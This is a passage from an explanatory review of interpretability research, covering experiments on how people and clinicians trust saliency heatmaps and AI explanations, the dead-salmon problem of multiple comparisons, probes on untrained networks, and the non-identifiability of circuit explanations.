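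Appearance made a much larger difference in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, where 65 graduate students saw gradient maps from three networks. The first had ordinary training and produced noisy maps. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and produced cleaner maps. The third had adversarial training and also smoothed its internal activations, which made the maps more coherent. Average trust in the classifications was 2.02 out of 5 for the first network, 3.08 for the second and 3.14 for the third.

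The networks with the tidier, more trusted maps were less accurate. The ordinary network classified about 90% of clothing images correctly and the other two about 80%, and the gap was similar for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Viewers therefore can't judge a network's accuracy by how tidy its maps are. The maps for the clothing images also scored almost the same on a measure of faithfulness (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23). The extra trust was partly justified, because adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool with altered images. The students were also judging individual classifications, not overall accuracy.

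Appearance mattered only in the second experiment, perhaps because the students saw all three kinds of map, while each participant in Kares and colleagues' experiment saw only one. An experiment on brain images similarly found that the scan impressed people only after they had seen another version.

### Misreading a correct map

Even an accurate heatmap can mislead people who misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, looked for such errors in heatmaps that shade each word of a sentence a darker red the more it matters. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. The shading was random and differed from person to person, so the researchers could separate the effect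 of the colour from that of the word.

Colour had by far the strongest influence on ratings, so readers mostly understood what the shading was meant to convey. But words with the same shading got different ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and fell for longer words. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with strongly positive or negative meanings. They also rose gradually during the experiment.

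A word's meaning affected the ratings, which suggests that some people rated how important the word seemed to them instead of answering the question they were asked. One participant could not see why a full stop would matter and gave it 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Such readers adjust their reading of the map towards their own idea of good reasoning. If a network did rely on punctuation, they would dismiss the evidence for it.

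The effect of word length has held up well. Schuff and colleagues found it again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, although the ratings levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling. It also appeared in a third experiment that used integrated gradients instead of random shading, while the effects of sentence length and order did not. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed it on passages from Wikipedia, with both random shading and a widely used method called SHAP. The word-length effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts in a further test.

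A more faithful method would not correct this error, because readers make it when they interpret the map. The error also makes forward simulation harder to interpret, since a person may fail to predict a model's output either because the map was wrong or because they misread a correct one.

### Highlights that reduced trust

Random explanations sometimes reduce people's trust in a system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with help from one of three classifiers, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. Each classifier was shown with faithful highlights on about four words per tweet, random highlights, or no highlights. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers, about 32 for each of the nine combinations.

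With the 76%-accurate classifier, average trust on a 19-item questionnaire was 2.6 with faithful highlights, 2.6 with no highlights and 2.2 with random ones. Participants' sense of understanding fell more, from 3.8 with faithful highlights to 2.9 with random ones. These results are the clearest evidence that people don't accept just any explanation.

The result did not hold for the other classifiers. Trust in the 97% classifier was 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 without any. Trust in the 3% classifier was about 2 regardless of the highlights, so faithful explanations did not increase it. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the quality of the explanation did.

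Papenmeier and colleagues also recorded whether participants changed their labels after seeing the classifier's. With the 76% classifier, participants switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one about equally often in each group, in 11% to 13% of the possible cases. But when they and the classifier had chosen the same wrong label, participants shown random highlights abandoned it in 19% of the possible cases, compared with 9% for faithful highlights and 5% for none. The random highlights may have encouraged them to reconsider.

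With the 97% accurate classifier, faithful highlights appear to have misled people more often than random ones. People adopted the classifier's wrong label in 36% of the possible cases when the highlights were faithful, 17% when they were random and 6% when there were none. Because the classifier was so rarely wrong, each person had only about one chance to follow it into error, so these figures rest on very few decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. Still, the group without highlights followed the classifier into error least often and reported the most trust in it.

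### Maps that made people expect mistakes

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) found in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that saliency maps can make people more sceptical even when nobody has tampered with the maps. Their 631 participants looked at a photograph and predicted which of two labels an image classifier had given it. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". Participants could suspect the mistake from a map that marks the weathervane more strongly than the building.

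Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would. They correctly predicted its answer 85% of the time when it was right but only 33% of the time when it was wrong. Saliency maps made them better at predicting its wrong answers and worse at predicting its right ones.

The regression results suggest that the maps changed people's general suspicion more than their ability to spot mistakes. The maps lowered the odds that a person would expect a correct answer by about 35% when the classifier was wrong and by about 43% when it was right. If the maps had helped people tell errors from correct answers, the odds would have fallen more when the classifier was wrong.

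Extra suspicion is useful only if the classifier fails often enough. In this experiment, the classifier had misclassified two-thirds of the photographs. People who saw maps together with well-chosen example images correctly predicted 55% of its answers overall, compared with 50% for people without explanations. They did 11.4 percentage points better on its errors and 6.4 points worse on its correct answers, so their overall accuracy is higher only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the same figures imply an overall accuracy of about 75%, compared with 80% without explanations.

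Yang and colleagues found that a heatmap can lower people's confidence in an AI, but they did not include random maps, so their results don't show whether people lower it for the right reason. They also warned participants that the "robot" sometimes makes mistakes and told them to look closely, which may have made participants more likely to find fault.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two experiments measured trust differently. In the age-guessing experiment, Chu and colleagues measured how closely people followed a prediction, and a person can reasonably follow a good prediction while thinking little of the map beside it. In the tweet experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues used a questionnaire about the system. People in both experiments had lower opinions of the system or its explanations when the highlighting was random, so the two studies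 conflict less than their headline results suggest.

People also differed in how well they could check the AI's answers. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive, so participants would have noticed that the 76% classifier made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets. Nonsensical highlights gave them another reason to doubt it. The 97% classifier made hardly any mistakes, and people trusted it equally with faithful and random highlights. People who guessed ages couldn't check the AI this way, because an age that is wrong by eight years can still look plausible.

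Papenmeier and colleagues connect this to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others. People agreed to a request more readily when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one. When agreeing had more serious consequences, people paid attention and the quality of the reason mattered. By this account, people accept a random heatmap as long as nothing prompts them to examine it.

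Some faults are also easier to see than others. Anyone can tell that something is odd when a heatmap highlights a patch of wall or the word "the". But nothing looks odd when a heatmap on an unfamiliar curve has moved slightly to one side, and Baer and colleagues designed their task so that common sense would not help. Common sense can also mislead people when a network really does use something odd, such as the snow in the wolf photographs.

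Prior knowledge may matter for the same reason. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and others in which people identified birds with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes deliberately wrong. The wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

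## Heatmaps and written explanations given to clinicians

Experiments with clinicians only partly support the idea that wrong explanations do most harm to non-experts. Experienced doctors accept fewer of an AI's mistakes, but clinicians have not reliably treated a heatmap that highlights absurd places as a warning, even though doctors know where the signs of a disease should appear on an X-ray. In one experiment, clinicians accepted more mistakes when given written explanations than when given heatmaps.

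### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, directly compared heatmaps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, recruited mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone for 20 images, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. Participants rated the finding as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The same image classifier made all the suggestions and was right 70% of the time in every format, though participants believed they were working with four different AIs.

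Three experienced radiologists had decided beforehand which of the AI's suggestions were right and had rated how medically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. These ratings do not measure faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its suggestion. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

Averaged over all cases, the explanation format made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text for a wrong suggestion was highly rated, they were about 10 points more likely to accept the suggestion than with no explanation. Text helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, because participants accepted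 the suggestion anyway. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations led participants to follow more of the correct advice (74.6%, up from 69.9%), but did not help them reject wrong advice. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

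Heatmaps had a different effect in Kayser and colleagues' experiment because participants paid more attention to the quality of the heatmaps. The table shows accuracy for cases in which the quality of the explanation matched the advice, with better explanations for correct advice and worse ones for incorrect advice.

| Format | Accuracy in matched cases | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
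|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 77% | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 79% | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 76.5% | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Heatmap and text | 84% | 2.05 | 43.1 |

The paper reports the accuracy for text and the gaps between the formats, and the other percentages follow from these. It reports the gain from combining heatmap and text as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. If 4.3 is correct, the accuracy without an explanation would be 79%, the same as with a heatmap.

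In mismatched cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Anyone who trusts an AI whenever its explanation looks medically sensible will do well in matched cases and badly in mismatched ones, so the results show that participants used the heatmaps as a cue, but not that they learned how the network worked.

Participants liked text best and heatmaps least. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. After correction for multiple comparisons, some differences in accuracy are no longer significant, but the benefit of combining heatmaps and text in matched cases remains.

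These results agree with the brain-image experiments, in which words usually influenced readers more than pictures did. But here the text and heatmaps also differed in content. The text described the location, size and severity of what the AI had supposedly found, and how certain it was, while a heatmap only marks a region and the doctor still has to decide what is there. The model also wrote the text to fit the suggested finding, so the text supported the suggestion whether or not the suggestion was correct.

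### Heatmaps that should have been a warning

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that an AI is systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. The AI's predictions were systematically biased for three of those six. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see them without.

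Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This loss was mostly in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

The researchers had made the fault easy to see by having the biased AI's heatmaps mark only areas unrelated to the disease. One example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* is low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions, but concluded that the heatmaps had "seemingly no effect" on their overreliance.

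The heatmaps may still have given some protection. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. At the upper end, they would have undone more than half of the damage. If most clinicians had understood the warning, we would expect the heatmaps to have undone all of it, and the trial rules that out. The participants were also not specialists in reading X-rays, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might understand AI explanations better.

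### How experts and laypeople judge a heatmap

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various AI models. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Participants saw a heatmap that marked either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, with a score for how faithful it was to the model. The researchers invented the models, drew the heatmaps by hand, made the scores either very high or very low, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

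Doctors rated each model on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). When the faithfulness score was high, they rated a model 1.81 points higher if the heatmap marked a relevant area than if it marked an irrelevant one. When the score was low, the difference was 1.11 points. The faithfulness score made less difference. A high score raised the rating by 0.82 points when the heatmap marked a relevant area, which was not significant after correction for 36 tests, and by 0.11 points when it marked an irrelevant one.

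A doctor can sensibly reject a model because a faithful heatmap marks the wrong place. But doctors who favour a model because an unfaithful heatmap marks the right place are making a mistake, and any method whose maps look anatomically sensible whatever the network has learned can mislead them.

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is weak. In the X-ray task, the faithfulness score raised the students' ratings by only 0.32 and 0.09 points, and neither effect was significant. The clearest support comes from another task, in which doctors who did not know how to tell male from female butterflies judged models that did so, but only one of the two comparisons there was significant.

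The butterfly task also shows that people need little expertise to judge a heatmap by which part of the image it marks. The researchers taught the students to recognise the male's black spots and thin veins. The students then rated models 1.05 to 1.5 points higher when the heatmap marked the relevant parts, much as the doctors had done with X-rays.

Greater expertise seems to protect people from wrong advice, at least partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

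Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where an AI wrongly marked some blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable without the marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers judged 63% unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers. It also doesn't show what adding an explanation would do, because the marks were both the AI's advice and a picture of that advice.

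### Recent trials

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They first saw the X-rays alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's written verdict and its confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Average accuracy was 52.2% with the X-rays alone, 52.8% after the heatmap and 60.6% after the verdict. When the AI was right, the heatmap left accuracy at 49.2% and the verdict raised it to 62.6%.

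These results don't fairly compare pictures with words, because everyone saw the heatmap before the verdict, and a heatmap alone shows which parts of the image the AI used but not its verdict. Even so, students said they changed their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap and recovered after the verdict.

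*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written advice without heatmaps on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 patients, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4 (first released in 2023). Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

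In this trial, radiologists were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it came with reasoning. They did so about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it, so text doesn't always cause the overreliance that Kayser and colleagues found. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, was far more misleading. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases.

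Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was correct for 80% of patients when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the short answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that heatmaps can mislead people who dislike them. The 33 physicians and medical students in the study rated heatmaps 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation, yet heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses of any format. Participants did not object to pictures in general, since they gave the highest understandability rating, 4.18, to a simple box around the suspected disease combined with a written report. The result on false diagnoses is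 tentative, because participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis in each format, and some cases may have been harder than others.

In an experiment reported in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners trusted an AI most when it highlighted the key evidence in a text. The format did not significantly affect their accuracy, but they were right more than 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

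### Little persuasion or little information

On average, heatmaps change clinicians' accuracy very little. In one experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons were right about 82.5% of brain scans without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* looks at explanations of all kinds and counts five studies in which they improved performance, six in which they had no effect, and two in which they made it worse.

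Heatmaps may have little effect because they don't persuade clinicians, which would make them fairly harmless. Or they may tell clinicians too little about the AI's reliability, in which case they fail as a safeguard. The average effect doesn't show which explanation is right. An experiment in which all the advice is correct, such as *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doesn't either, because anything that increases agreement with the advice also increases accuracy.

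The useful cases for testing whether heatmaps persuade or inform clinicians are those in which the AI is wrong. Heatmaps persuade if sensible-looking ones make clinicians accept more wrong advice than they would without a heatmap, and they inform if absurd ones make clinicians accept less. Jabbour and colleagues tested absurd heatmaps and found no clear reduction in errors, which supports the view that heatmaps inform too little. They did not pair wrong advice with sensible-looking heatmaps, so their trial provides little evidence about persuasion.

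Kayser and colleagues' results count against both explanations as general rules. When the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with medically sensible heatmaps than with poor ones. Those who correctly rejected wrong advice also found a heatmap more useful the less correct it was. Heatmaps evidently led people to trust the AI's advice in some cases and doubt it in others, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the average.

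Differences in the instructions may explain why absurd heatmaps worked as a warning in some experiments but not in Jabbour's. Han and colleagues asked doctors to judge the model, and the doctors rated it much lower when the heatmap was in the wrong place. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been, partly to make them engage with it. Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and may not have stopped to ask what a bright patch outside the lungs implied about the AI. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same heatmaps and asking only one group to assess the AI first.

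Clinicians may not be able to report how explanations affect them. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy and their trust in an AI, even when they were unaware of it. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". But radiologists can't tell from their knowledge of anatomy whether a heatmap really shows what the AI used. Kayser, Jabbour and Han did not include heatmaps from a randomised network, so their experiments don't show whether clinicians would notice one.

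## The dead salmon and its counterpart in language models

Brain images can show coloured spots where there was no brain activity. The best-known demonstration used a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes comparable analyses of a language model that had learned nothing. These analyses also gave positive results, but only some of those results came about in the same way as the spots in the fish.

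### A fish in the scanner

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment whose only participant was a dead salmon about 18 inches long. The researchers put it in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The photographs alternated with 12-second periods of rest.

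An fMRI scanner divides the space it scans into thousands of small boxes called voxels and records a signal from each one every few seconds. For every voxel, Bennett and colleagues tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001) and the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested, 16 were active, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Their 2010 journal article also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column.

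Retellings sometimes exaggerate the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the active voxels as predictive of emotional situations, but the salmon analysis only compared periods when photographs were shown with periods of rest. The same analysis of a living person could not have shown that a region distinguishes one emotion from another.

### The arithmetic of many tests

The spots appeared because the analysis ran thousands of tests. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 independent tests where there is nothing to find. With a threshold of p < 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false hit, so we should expect 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false hits. A threshold of p < 0.001 reduces the expected number to 10, but the chance of getting none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

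For the salmon, 8,064 × 0.001 gives about 8 false hits, half as many as Bennett and colleagues found. The voxels were not independent, which can explain the difference. Bennett and colleagues smoothed their data, as brain researchers routinely do, by blending each voxel's signal with those of its neighbours. Smoothed noise forms patches, so false hits tend to come several at a time, and their number varies more from scan to scan.

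The patches also cast doubt on a common safeguard, ignoring any spot smaller than a set number of voxels. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which random noise almost always produced significant clusters, even with a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. The expected number of false hits falls from 500 to 0.05, so the chance of even one is at most 5%. But many real effects are too weak to meet such a strict threshold.

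A more lenient correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tests concern real effects, all strong enough to detect. Without a correction, the other 9,900 tests add 495 false hits, so 83% of the hits are false. To keep the share below 5%, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/10,000, and counts every result up to that one as a hit. This typically leaves about 105 hits, of which 5 are false.

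Bennett and colleagues applied both types of correction to the salmon scans, using a method better suited to smoothed data than Bonferroni's. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%.

Most published studies already used such corrections. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, 347 of 490 fMRI studies had corrected for multiple comparisons. Correction was less common at one conference poster session, where only 9 of 42 researchers had done it. The salmon result is therefore evidence against uncorrected brain images rather than against fMRI in general.

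### Film reviews in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gave 300 film reviews from IMDb to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. In each layer, the paper averaged the lists of numbers BERT uses to represent a review's words into one list per review, then looked for traces of sentiment, meaning whether the review was positive or negative.

The first panel of their figure is a grid with layers along one axis and principal components along the other. A principal component is a direction along which the averaged activations vary a great deal. A cell is coloured if the reviews' positions along that direction correlate with their sentiment at p < 0.05. With 300 reviews, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough, though it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. A grid of 12 layers and 50 components, for example, would have 600 cells, and about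 30 of them would be coloured by chance alone.

This result has the same problem as the salmon scan. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons in order to demonstrate the problem, and they expect that none of the correlations would remain significant if they did.

The second panel comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict something about the input. The probe predicted the sentiment of reviews it had not been trained on more accurately than guessing would. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the effect only in the grid, although the paper gives this as its reason for calling the figure the easy case. The probe's success did not come from running many tests, and more data would strengthen the evidence for it.

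### What a probe finds in random activations

The probe can succeed because the reviews contain the information and a random network doesn't destroy it. Suppose a network represents each word by two random numbers, with "great" as (0.3, −1.2), "awful" as (−0.8, 0.5) and "film" as (1.0, 0.4). The average for "great film" is (0.65, −0.4), and for "awful film" it is (0.1, 0.45). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 1.05 for the positive review and −0.35 for the negative one, so the sign separates them. The network's numbers are random and don't reflect what "great" means, but the probe learned from the labelled reviews which numbers go with praise.

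*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives strong evidence for this explanation in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Zhang and Bowman trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. With all the training data, probes on an untrained LSTM were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained model. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical labels, the gap was 8 points.

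Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising which words go with which labels. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the untrained network did worse than probes on every trained one, and worse than giving each word its most common label. They also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations at one position. Probes on the untrained network did this better than probes on any trained network, so the untrained network had preserved word identity particularly well.

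The same seems to hold for BERT. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that probes on two randomly initialised BERT-type models relied mostly on the identity of words and hardly on their order.

In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), an untrained network did well even on a task that a plain collection of word vectors could not solve, which suggests that the architecture contributed, not just word identity. However, the network's word vectors came from a trained model, so the system was not entirely untrained.

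Some methods find much less in a random network than in a trained one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search of language models for individual dimensions that mark a recognisable concept. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The random versions had no coherent features, and the paper attributes their above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors.

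### Comparing with random networks instead of guessing

Since the probe really does beat guessing, a fairer test is whether it does better on a trained network than on random ones. The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a test. Researchers randomise the network B times, train a new probe on each random version, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

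If the trained network beats all 20 random versions, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But researchers who test 12 layers separately face the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction would require a p of at most 0.05/12, which is only possible with at least 239 random versions.

The researchers applied the test to three findings:

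- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT still stood out, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with always choosing the most common label.
- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Even with random layers, they accounted for about 38% of the variation in the coordinates. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, but by the last layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation between random versions.

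The sentiment result shows that accuracy above chance, even well above it, is poor evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might detect it.

The geography test instead measures only what the layers added, because the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors. The 38% therefore includes whatever the model had learned about place names in those vectors. The result also shows that a small difference can be statistically overwhelming, since random versions of a network may all score nearly the same.

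### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error** comes from limited data, random variation or a missing correction. The coloured cells in the grid are an example.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. This function is called XOR. The best weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, is 0.5 in every case, which is never right.
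- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when either of two parts of a network could have produced its answer.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another. The probe measured whether sentiment can be read from the activations, which doesn't show that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with the first failure, and comparisons with random networks deal with much of the last. The paper argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem, because more of the same data does not remove it.

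Suppose that parts A and B of a network receive the same signal, and the network answers "yes" if either is active. Researchers often test an explanation of a network's behavior by removing every part the explanation leaves out. If they keep only A, the network still answers correctly, so they may conclude that A produces the answer. But if they had kept only B, they would have reached the same conclusion about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help them choose, because the two are equally simple.

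The choice has practical consequences. Someone who believed that only A mattered might remove it to stop the network from answering "yes", but the network would still answer "yes" through B. That result would reveal the mistake. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which parts can replace each other, or in what circumstances, so they may not know which experiment to run.

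### How many explanations can fit

An earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to describe every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

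One unit can fit several gates because its activations have more than two levels. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The unit is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if we raise that threshold to 0.75.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

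These totals overstate the disagreement, partly because every unit had to be treated as a yes-or-no gate. The unit in the example computes an average, which neither "OR" nor "AND" fully describes. The 85 circuits do not depend on that requirement. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

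They also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This case is less like the dead salmon because the network does compute the gate. An explanation of how it does so may well be true, though it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

### Other views of the problem

Some researchers would respond to these failures by building better methods rather than using more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes or adding random baselines, are in effect statistical remedies.

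Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. The paper does not dispute this, but points out that the evidence must then be enough to identify that algorithm. Criteria such as simplicity can narrow the choice, but they fail when the candidates are equally simple, as A and B are.

Another view is that explanations are summary statistics of a network's behaviour and do not identify causes. This works for some purposes, but not for claiming that a component carries out a certain step, because that claim is about what would happen if someone changed the component.

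The pragmatic view is the most serious challenge to the emphasis on non-identifiability. If an explanation helps people predict and control a network, it may not matter that a different one would do equally well. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. The paper largely takes this view, but adds that a test of usefulness needs a comparison with a random network. The example of A and B suggests a further limit, since two explanations can make the same predictions in every test so far and different ones about the next intervention.

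The paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. It also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation.

### Where the comparison with brain scanning fails

The dead salmon is a good analogy for the grid of correlations but not for the probe. No information from the photographs reached the fish's brain, so the active voxels could only be noise. The film reviews did pass through the random network, so the probe could pick up real information about them. A closer parallel to the probe would be a classifier trained on the pixels of the photographs, which might well learn to recognise the emotions shown even though a photograph has no emotions itself.

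Brain researchers also have less control over their null comparisons. They can analyse simulated noise or scan a dead salmon, but a dead salmon differs from a living person in many ways besides the absence of thought. They can't copy a participant's brain, scramble its connections and scan it again. With a neural network, researchers can keep the architecture and inputs the same and remove only the training. They can also randomise a few layers, shuffle the labels or use a copy from partway through training, depending on what they want to rule out. Some of these comparisons take no more computation than running the network once on the same inputs.

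## Feature dashboards from untrained networks and random features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on random language models have produced features that are often about as easy to label as features from trained models, at least by the usual measures. This may be more surprising than a probe finding sentiment in a random network, because the probe succeeds partly by training on labelled reviews, while researchers train SAEs without labels.

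### How an SAE produces features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a 512-unit part of a one-layer language model. One of these units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixtures may result from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units. Each unit then belongs to several patterns. This works as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

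An SAE is meant to undo the mixing. Let x be the list of activations at one position in a text. The SAE approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

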